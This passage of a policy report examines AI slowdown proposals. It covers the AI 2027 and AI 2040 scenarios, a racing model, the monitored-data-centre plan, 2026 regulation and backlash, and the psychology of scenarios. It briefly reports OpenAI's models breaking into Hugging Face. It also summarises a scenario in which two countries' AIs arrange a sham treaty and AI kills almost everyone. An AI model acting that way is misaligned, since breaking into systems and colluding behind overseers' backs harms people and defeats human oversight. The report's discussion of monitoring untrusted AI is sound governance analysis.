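| Dealings with China | The President refuses a pause, and a later treaty is a sham that the two countries' AIs arrange | The two countries sign a treaty in July 2028 and start replacing their chips |
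| The world in 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | People are rich, and the United States dominates a world government |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. It succeeds because researchers can read the new models' reasoning and quickly find a training method that works. The AI Futures Project calls its technical assumptions in this ending optimistic and does not recommend either path. Kokotajlo has since said that a few months are probably not enough, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

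Slowing down also concentrates power. To protect OpenBrain's shrinking lead, the government makes the company's American rivals sell it most of their chips, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The committee then controls superintelligence, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

### Why a leader can't afford to be careful

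Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the committee's dilemma in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the developer hates losing to that rival.

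Suppose there are two developers and both know the gap in capability between them, Δ. The most safety the leader can choose without tempting the other to overtake is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so its expected payoff would be just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so overtaking gains it nothing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which beats the 0.3 it would get from losing.

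The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Both would prefer the leader to take no risks, which would raise the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, but neither can bring this about alone.

| Gap between the developers | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.25 | If enmity is 0.5 | If enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
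| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A close race is more dangerous because the leader has less time to be careful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of *AI 2027*, describes such a race, with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

Knowing more about one's rivals can also raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is about 67% when both developers know the gap between their capabilities, compared with 50% when neither knows any capability, including its own. A developer that knows it is only just ahead cuts its safety precautions almost to zero.

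In the model, everybody understands the danger and nobody can make a binding promise. In practice, some executives think their AI is safe and would race without feeling any dilemma. For the others, an enforceable agreement would remove the reason to neglect safety, because being careful would no longer mean losing the race.

### How *AI 2040* delays superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement, which the group calls Plan A and recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with the deal and would have arrived in 2030 without it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that its American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments act in their own interests and sometimes try to cheat. China agrees because it shares American fears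 and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two governments begin by finding the chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can make sure new chips go to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Governments could trace an estimated 98.5% of them. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to the long-standing ones for eggs and milk.

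Next, the chips go to monitored data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. Researchers still have to work out many practical details, including how to detect hidden back doors in large numbers of chips.

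Progress continues under a limit on permitted AI capabilities, which both countries raise together from the early 2030s. Existing companies still train and sell the models. Most of the improvement comes from more computing power, because regulators hold back new algorithms.

Companies also have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. This lets outsiders look for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties, and it helps other companies catch up. It also helps anyone running a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, estimates how much it would help such a project under three levels of openness.

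| Research policy | Share of AI progress that secret projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected auditors see everything and publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep algorithms as secret as possible | 7% | 0% |

In the mid-2030s both countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, leaving it at about the level of the best human experts. These systems aren't assumed to be trustworthy, so they work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Under these conditions they help people work out how to align smarter AI. Superintelligence follows around 2040, but the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved by then.

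Slowing AI research in this scenario does not stop AI from spreading. In the meantime, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Kokotajlo says it would be much better if companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, which is the reverse of what they are doing.

### Why the authors would not wait longer

Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the agreement would collapse. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One author estimates a 50% chance that a slowdown breaks down or weakens badly within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 6.7% a year, and a 25-year agreement would have an 18% chance of surviving.

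The risk of a secret project is another reason not to wait. Alexander assumes that China hides the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, and reports that a project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20%. In a discussion under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the authors gives about a 10% chance to a narrower event, a project reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040.

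Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI possible on much smaller computers, and nobody could monitor them all. Finally, delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

How people use a slowdown matters as well as how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% with ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the first assumes that the deal holds. But they explain one objection to a pause that begins too early, when researchers could only study AI unlike the kind that eventually becomes dangerous.

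The team puts the probability that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Combining these estimates gives a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and catastrophe is avoided. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve alignment in time.

### Computing power that piles up during a pause

The agreement holds back software while companies keep building data centres, so if it broke down, developers would resume the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, calculates how much faster the race would then be, with computing power growing about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times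 faster.

| When the deal breaks down | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625 | About 14 hours |

Companies could also immediately start using years of published algorithms that had been forbidden, and many more companies would have enough chips to try. Davidson thinks this matters little to somebody who already expects an uncontrolled explosion to kill everyone, but a great deal to somebody who thinks a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, because the pause could then create the danger it was meant to avoid.

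Part of the case for the extra chips is that governments can guard hardware more easily than ideas. More computing power also lets developers avoid efficient but risky methods. For example, both countries could ban models whose reasoning people can't read and use larger, readable ones that perform as well.

To make the build-up reversible, the plan has each country put its new data centres within its rival's reach. American ones go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones go to Canada. The chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending permission. If either side breaks the deal, both lose their new machines, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country keeps a reserve that would restore roughly the balance from before the agreement.

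Davidson doubts that either government would enforce the deal. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works if both sides hold back, it works only if the injured side destroys the cheat's data centres and accepts the loss of its own. By 2040 China would have over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much in reserve. If China caught the Americans cheating, enforcing the deal would leave it further behind. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. They would have to act within days or hours, before the cheat could finish its models or copy them elsewhere.

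He suggests doing the opposite at first, by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. A government that starts this way can add chips later, whereas one that starts with chips would have to destroy them to change course. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, agrees that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. The disadvantages are that better software can leak to secret projects and that the resulting AI may be harder to understand.

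Another weakness of the plan is that open research and a more even division of chips bring China close to the United States. In the race model, the leader chooses almost no safety when the gap is small and enmity is high, so the plan would reduce the danger while it lasted but could make it worse than before if it failed. Davidson also worries that China might win the renewed race, but he sympathises with the plan overall because he thinks AI progress has to slow at some point.

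### Whether anyone could enforce the deal

Counting chips may be easier than agreeing on what a violation is. No instrument can show that a training method has become too dangerous in the way that radar can show a missile in the air. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would rely on experts who often disagree. The plan also has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until they agree.

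A government might hesitate to sign an agreement that lets its main rival wreck its economy after an argument like that. It might also fear that the rival would use this power for reasons unrelated to AI. Kokotajlo replies that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

The same critic questions whether China would want the deal. The United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and may not believe that a short American lead in AI could be fatal. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken China's motive, but says that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up.

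Algorithms that need less computing power are a more basic problem. A reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that researchers who publish freely will probably discover a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* considers a secret project with about 1.5 million top-end chips, the median estimate when the plan was written. If a human brain does about as much computing as one of these chips, the project could run more than a million AIs as efficient as brains.

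Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and one author replies that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. Another reader thinks that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. The plan restricts which algorithms companies may use but lets researchers discuss them, because Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. This openness is meant to make the deal trustworthy, but it is a gamble, because if someone found a very efficient method early, it would spread the method around the world.

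### Stopping instead of slowing

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would prohibit that research too. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that tracks chips and inspects data centres. But the coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the computing that the AI Futures Project says went into GPT-4. People could keep using existing AI.

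| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Rises under a shared ceiling, then stops at top-expert level | Stops near today's level |
| Research on more capable AI | Public, with limits on what companies may use | Illegal if it advances towards superintelligence |
| Help from better AI with alignment | A great deal | Little |
| Main weakness | A breakdown could start a much faster race | The ban may have to last for decades |

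MIRI's version of a halt handles the problem of efficient algorithms better, but only if governments can stop people from researching them. Inspectors can count chips in a building much more easily than they can tell what a researcher is working on. MIRI compared a halt with three other futures, in which the United States races alone, governments regulate lightly, or countries hold one another back with threats of sabotage, and judged that all three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

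The AI Futures Project takes a full shutdown seriously and says it might be better than Plan A. As Mowshowitz explains, the group prefers Plan A mainly because it expects an agreement to last longer if people benefit from it along the way. The choice therefore depends largely on whether politics or alignment is the harder problem. If alignment needs 50 years, a ten-year deal would help little, even if it were stable.

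### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited the decision in a statement reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted the government to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

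The race model predicts this of developers who understand the danger and have close rivals. But a company gives up nothing by asking for a rule that doesn't exist, so the statements are weak evidence that it would accept a strict one.

Talking about a slowdown carried legal risks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

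Presidents Trump and Xi went no further than general principles. After a summit in September, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The incident channel could one day help settle the kind of disputes that Plan A leaves open, but neither government announced limits on training or inspections of the other's data centres.

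Nobody chose the overall pace of AI progress in 2026, but it resulted partly from companies' decisions to use their best models for AI research. They could have chosen otherwise without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that governments require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. He also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since much of China's progress builds on American work, slowing American progress would also slow China's.

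If he is right, the American government has more freedom to slow down than the argument about losing to China implies. A single company has less freedom than the government, because its nearest rivals are also American and no law makes them slow down with it. The government could therefore have slowed much of the race in 2026 on its own.

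## Public backlash and regulation

A government that could slow its own AI companies still needs a reason to do it, and angry voters could provide one. People see AI do harm or take jobs, their opinion of it falls, politicians respond, and new rules limit what developers can do. If those limits slow progress, they also reduce the new harm that would make people angrier.

Most limits prompted by public backlash restrict the use or release of AI, and few restrict research inside the developer. Backlash can therefore slow diffusion without slowing capability progress, which widens the gap between the AI that companies have and the AI available to the public.

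| Limit | What it acts on | Effect on research inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on use, as in schools | Adoption | Almost none |
| Controls on release | The step from finished model to public product | Little at first, though the developer loses revenue and feedback from users |
| Opposition to data centres | The supply of computing power | Some, but the developer chooses whether research or customers get less |
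| Limits on training, or on computing power for research | Invention | Direct |

The last row is rare for practical reasons. Research happens out of public view and seldom hurts anyone outside the company until somebody uses the result. American law also protects scientific publication as speech. If the government tried to classify AI research, as it does some nuclear research, it might have to block publication in advance, which courts seldom allow. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service.

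### The American release controls of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, the government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer releases a model to other trusted partners. A draft rejected in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. The order calls the arrangement voluntary and, as Tech Policy Press notes, rules out mandatory licensing.

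The length of the wait matters more when progress is fast. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 9% in 14 days, 21% in 30 days and 77% in 90 days. If a company continues its research while holding back a finished model, its internal models get ahead of its public ones by roughly those amounts. A 30-day review probably adds less than 21% to that gap, because companies spend weeks testing a model anyway and the government can test it at the same time.

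Events soon overtook the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a few organisations vetted by the government (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

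Critics on the right and left reached the same conclusion about the Trump administration's framework. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto system of involuntary pre-approval, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) described it as voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and in mid-October Conner still could not tell which models it covered.

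The public had little to do with this episode. The administration acted on security fears, although Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it was mostly continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The episode therefore gives no evidence about whether public anger leads to limits, but it is a fair test of what release controls do once they exist.

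The controls do not seem to have slowed research much. METR still found that autumn that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled, and OpenAI began training the model behind its mathematical proofs at the end of August. This is weak evidence about stricter controls, since Anthropic's models were unavailable for only 19 days and nobody knows how fast either company would have moved without the controls. A year-long ban would cost a developer a great deal of revenue, which helps pay for chips. Stratfor also warned that the controls could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

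### Data centres

Opposition to data centres comes closest to limiting research, because companies train models and serve customers on the same kinds of chips. By July 2026 local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The group Data Center Watch valued blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion (cited in Techyes, 2026).

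The $64 billion in projects is a lot for town councils to hold up, but it is small next to the industry's plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in August that the technology giants building AI infrastructure had roughly $1.5 trillion in lease obligations, and $64 billion is about 4% of that. Some of the delayed projects will also go ahead later or in a different county.

Even a serious shortage of computing power might not slow research. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and expects 150 next year, of which it plans to use 60 for research and 90 for customers. Local opposition halves the growth, so it gets 125. If it protects its research, customers get 65 units, 28% fewer than planned. A company that expects automated research to decide the race has a strong reason to do this. The public would then face higher prices or tighter usage limits while the company's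 internal models improved on schedule.

People who object to a data centre usually worry more about immediate problems, such as electricity bills, than about superintelligence. Fortune (2025) found that anger over those bills had helped Democrats win big in Virginia and New Jersey that November. An opponent quoted by Fortune (2026) during protests at the G20 complained that the jobs last only for the few years of construction. But Brookings sees these local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI, and zoning meetings are among the few places where ordinary people can vote against AI.

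National politicians have been more cautious. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause, but in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Axios found only two potential Democratic presidential candidates who had expressed any support for pausing data centres. Money may be part of the reason. Leading the Future, a political fund financed mainly by OpenAI's president and two technology investors, has raised $140 million. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safeguards, has $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic.

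### Schools, states and Europe

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Both measures limit only use. Teachers may take longer to learn what the tools are good for, but developers lose almost nothing, and students can still open a chatbot at home.

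State laws cover a little more of what companies do internally. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have both passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The last requirement is unusual because it covers unreleased systems, but it does not restrict their internal use.

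The federal government has mostly opposed state AI laws. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and in June members of both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws. Even if the states won all these disputes, most of their rules would slow adoption but not research. Kokotajlo's proposed cap on computing power for research would slow research rather than adoption, but no government has adopted it.

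### What voters think, and how much they care

AI was unpopular well before the alarming events of the autumn. In February 2026 an earlier edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that most voters wanted to go slow on AI and trusted neither party to handle it. But politicians respond to unpopularity only if voters care enough to change their vote. McGuire notes in *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll of the issues Americans considered most important, but still expects it to be the top issue in the 2028 presidential election.

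Public concern about AI surged in September. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, attributes this to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Sinha's count, something similar has happened at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. No pause followed. The surge is good evidence that people were paying attention, but weaker evidence that they had changed their minds, since most already wanted to go slow. In the same month, Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

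Backlash can also give companies a reason to speed up. In August Amodei acknowledged a crisis of public trust and said that AI would need a breakthrough such as curing cancer to regain it. If other executives think the same way, they will see unpopularity as a reason to build more capable models.

### How scenarios treat backlash

In *AI 2027*, the backlash comes too late to have much effect. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance, and continues the race. A model that OpenBrain keeps secret doesn't yet take anyone's job, and the AI Futures Project notes that this gives officials "some breathing room". The first step of the loop requires visible harm, so a company that uses its best models only for research delays the reaction against them.

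In AI 2027, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The only result is the Oversight Committee, which can still vote to keep using Agent-4. Britain had negotiated a right to examine models before deployment, but OpenBrain defined deployment as external release, so British officials never saw the most important models, which were used internally. The American order of June 2026 has a similar weakness, since its 30-day period is also counted back from a release.

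Success in *AI 2040* depends on public backlash. In that scenario, a series of shocks like the one over Claude Mythos convinces the government that events are out of control. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that people with a plan ready get to shape it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the scenario's first law, a transparency act in 2027, changes little, and that AI then dominates the 2028 election. He somewhat regrets leaving serious domestic regulation out of the story, because he thinks many Americans want it regardless of what China does.

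But angry voters won't necessarily choose this particular plan. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* argues that most politicians see AI and China as separate problems, and that in a contest of dramatic promises the simplest one wins, which might be a government takeover of the AI companies. A takeover would satisfy people who resent technology executives, but the research could continue unchanged under new management.

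Some protesters do target research. In July 2026 marchers walked from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's. Their one demand was that the head of every major AI company promise to pause the development of frontier models if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand for its elegance. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition from 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted the government to be able to slow development. Employees matter to this loop because they can see what is happening inside a company before it hurts anybody outside.

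For Narayanan and Kapoor, political reaction is an ordinary part of diffusion. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan lists new labour laws among the changes factories needed for electrification, and he expects AI to require similar ones. He also warned AI researchers that the backlash would be even stronger if they let AI take over their work without setting boundaries. On this view, a school ban or a rule about medical advice is how a society works out what AI is for, though such rules do not cover a developer's internal use of AI.

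### The nuclear precedent

Public reaction can help slow a technology for decades, as it did with nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American regulators demanded expensive changes to reactors still under construction, and no utility began building a new one until 2013. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished at a cost of about $6 billion but never went into commercial service, largely because the county refused to take part in evacuation plans. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open a reactor their country had already built.

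Public fear was only one cause of the decline in American reactor construction. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. France had protests too, but its government kept building reactors, and the country still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

A data centre, like a nuclear reactor, is large, has neighbours, and needs permits. But a reactor's customers could get identical electricity from coal or gas, so they would notice little difference if they rejected it, whereas many voters use AI every day. A company can also serve a model from another state or country. Most importantly, the nuclear industry learned by building plants, so much of its learning stopped when construction did, while an AI developer can keep learning by using its models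 on its own research.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match for that last point. Radioactive fallout from bomb tests alarmed people in the 1950s, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The tests moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced the harm that people could see, while weapons development continued. Foreign governments could detect the larger underground explosions with seismographs, but they have no comparable instrument for detecting what a company does with an unreleased model in its own data centre.

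## Why stories driven by pace attract writers and readers

Few people outside AI companies can see unreleased models at work, so many first encounter the idea of runaway AI progress in a story. *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, and a video about it has had millions of views. The blogger titotal (2025), a computational physicist, suggests in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the scenario spread because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. If so, its popularity is weak evidence that events will unfold as it describes. People may write, believe and share fast scenarios for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are.

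### How detail makes a story convincing

Every detail an author adds to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, because two events together can't be more likely than either one on its own. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people often judge the more detailed description to be more likely, a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, to 142 undergraduates and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

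Some psychologists reply that the students took "probable" to mean something like "fitting". That can't be the whole explanation, because 56% of another group made the same mistake when they chose which statement to bet on.

Professional forecasters made this mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events.

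The invasion gave the forecasters a cause to think about. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the whole sequence. *AI 2027* has many such links. China's theft of a model explains why the race is so close, and the close race explains why officials hesitate to slow down. Each link makes the next event easier to believe, even though every added event makes the complete story less likely.

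Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now MIRI and was among the first to warn about superintelligence, applied the finding to futurists in *Conjunction Fallacy*. He asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

Just picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no further difference. In another experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major bowl game, but their predictions of its season record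 did not change.

The effect appears on some questions and not on others, and a student's guess about football is weak evidence of how a government official would react to a long scenario. Still, the AI Futures Project was counting on a similar effect. Lifland told AXRP that the danger feels "more pressing or real" in a scenario than in an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read a scenario to the end.

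### Why multiplying the steps can mislead too

Readers can resist a vivid scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The steps in most AI scenarios aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to them.

Suppose all ten steps depend on whether AI can do research by itself. There is an 80% chance that it can, in which case each step is 98% likely, and a 20% chance that it can't, in which case each step is 58% likely. Each step is still 90% likely overall, but the chance of all ten rises to 65% because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

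The multiplication also gives the chance of one exact story, while most readers care about the ending. If China failed to steal a model, it might still catch up through its own research, and the race would be just as close. If four independent routes lead to the same ending and each is 20% likely, the chance that at least one of them happens is 59%.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Delay can usually happen in many such ways. An AI product might spread slowly because of a lawsuit, a chip shortage, a strike, a badly publicised mistake or a hospital's old software. If each independently has a 20% chance of holding the product back, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. None makes much of a story, so people who think about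 the future mainly through scenarios will probably underestimate the chance of delay.

That doesn't make a detailed story about slow adoption more likely than a detailed story about fast progress. It is fairer to compare broad claims, such as the claim that AI will do most AI research by 2030.

### What a plot needs

Kokotajlo writes scenarios by starting in the present, guessing what the next year will bring, and then continuing from that guess. Lifland points out that always choosing the most likely event would make the story too calm. A dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month is unlikely in any particular month, but has a 52% chance of happening within two years. This is a good reason to include some surprises, but the writer still has to choose which ones. Lifland thinks his team should perhaps have included more.

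Gradual adoption is much harder to turn into a plot than rapid progress in capabilities. *AI 2027* has one leading company, one foreign rival and a committee that must vote. A story about thousands of hospitals that each spend ten years changing how they work would have no main character or deadline, and much of its action would be contract negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor made their case for gradual adoption in an essay rather than a story. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and Lifland thinks the rewriting probably contributed a great deal to its success.

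Experts who expect AI to transform the world within three years have a stronger reason to drop other work and warn people than experts who expect the change to take 40 years. Scenario writers are therefore not a random sample of experts, and published scenarios would lean towards fast progress even if experts as a whole did not.

Even the year a scenario is set in can make advanced AI seem closer than its authors expect. When work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. His median had moved later by the time the scenario came out, but changing the dates would have required a lot of rewriting, and 2027 was still close to the authors' most likely year. Many readers took 2027 for the authors' median, which was later. If all forecasters set their stories in the year they thought most likely, the stories would on average be too early, even if all the forecasts were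 sound.

### Whose interests the stories serve

Some critics think fast scenarios are popular because AI companies benefit from them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan calls warnings of superintelligence "politics masked as predictions". On this account, a company that warns of superintelligence while building it looks like the only responsible guardian of a dangerous technology, which helps it raise money and keep outsiders from interfering. A predicted date five to 20 years away is close enough to justify investment now but far enough away that the company won't soon be held to account. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to existing harms, such as software that dictates the movements of warehouse workers.

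O'Sullivan also points to the people who fund and spread these ideas. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through careful calculation, have put a lot of money into AI safety research, and the movement encourages its members to take government jobs. Journalists report each new model as a step towards AGI, often relying on what its developer told them.

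One reply is that many writers of these stories have left the companies or oppose them. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and now wants governments to slow it down, and OpenBrain is an unflattering portrait of an AI company. Williams adds that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, not only company staff, take imminent superintelligence seriously.

This is a good answer to the charge about motives, but a story can help a company even if its author didn't intend it to. An official who reads that a two-month lead could decide who controls the future may conclude that the leading company needs more chips and fewer rules.

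The claim that such stories protect companies from regulation is weaker. O'Sullivan's own examples include President Biden's executive order on AI, which put its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models. Companies that want to avoid them might prefer the view that AI is a normal technology. Both views can be useful to somebody, so knowing who benefits is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it can't show which view is right.

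### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came with five research appendices and the code for its simulations. titotal examined the forecast of when AI would become a superhuman coder, which the AI Futures Project has since replaced with a newer model. The original method extended METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at ten years. The authors gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for any number of doublings is less than

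4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

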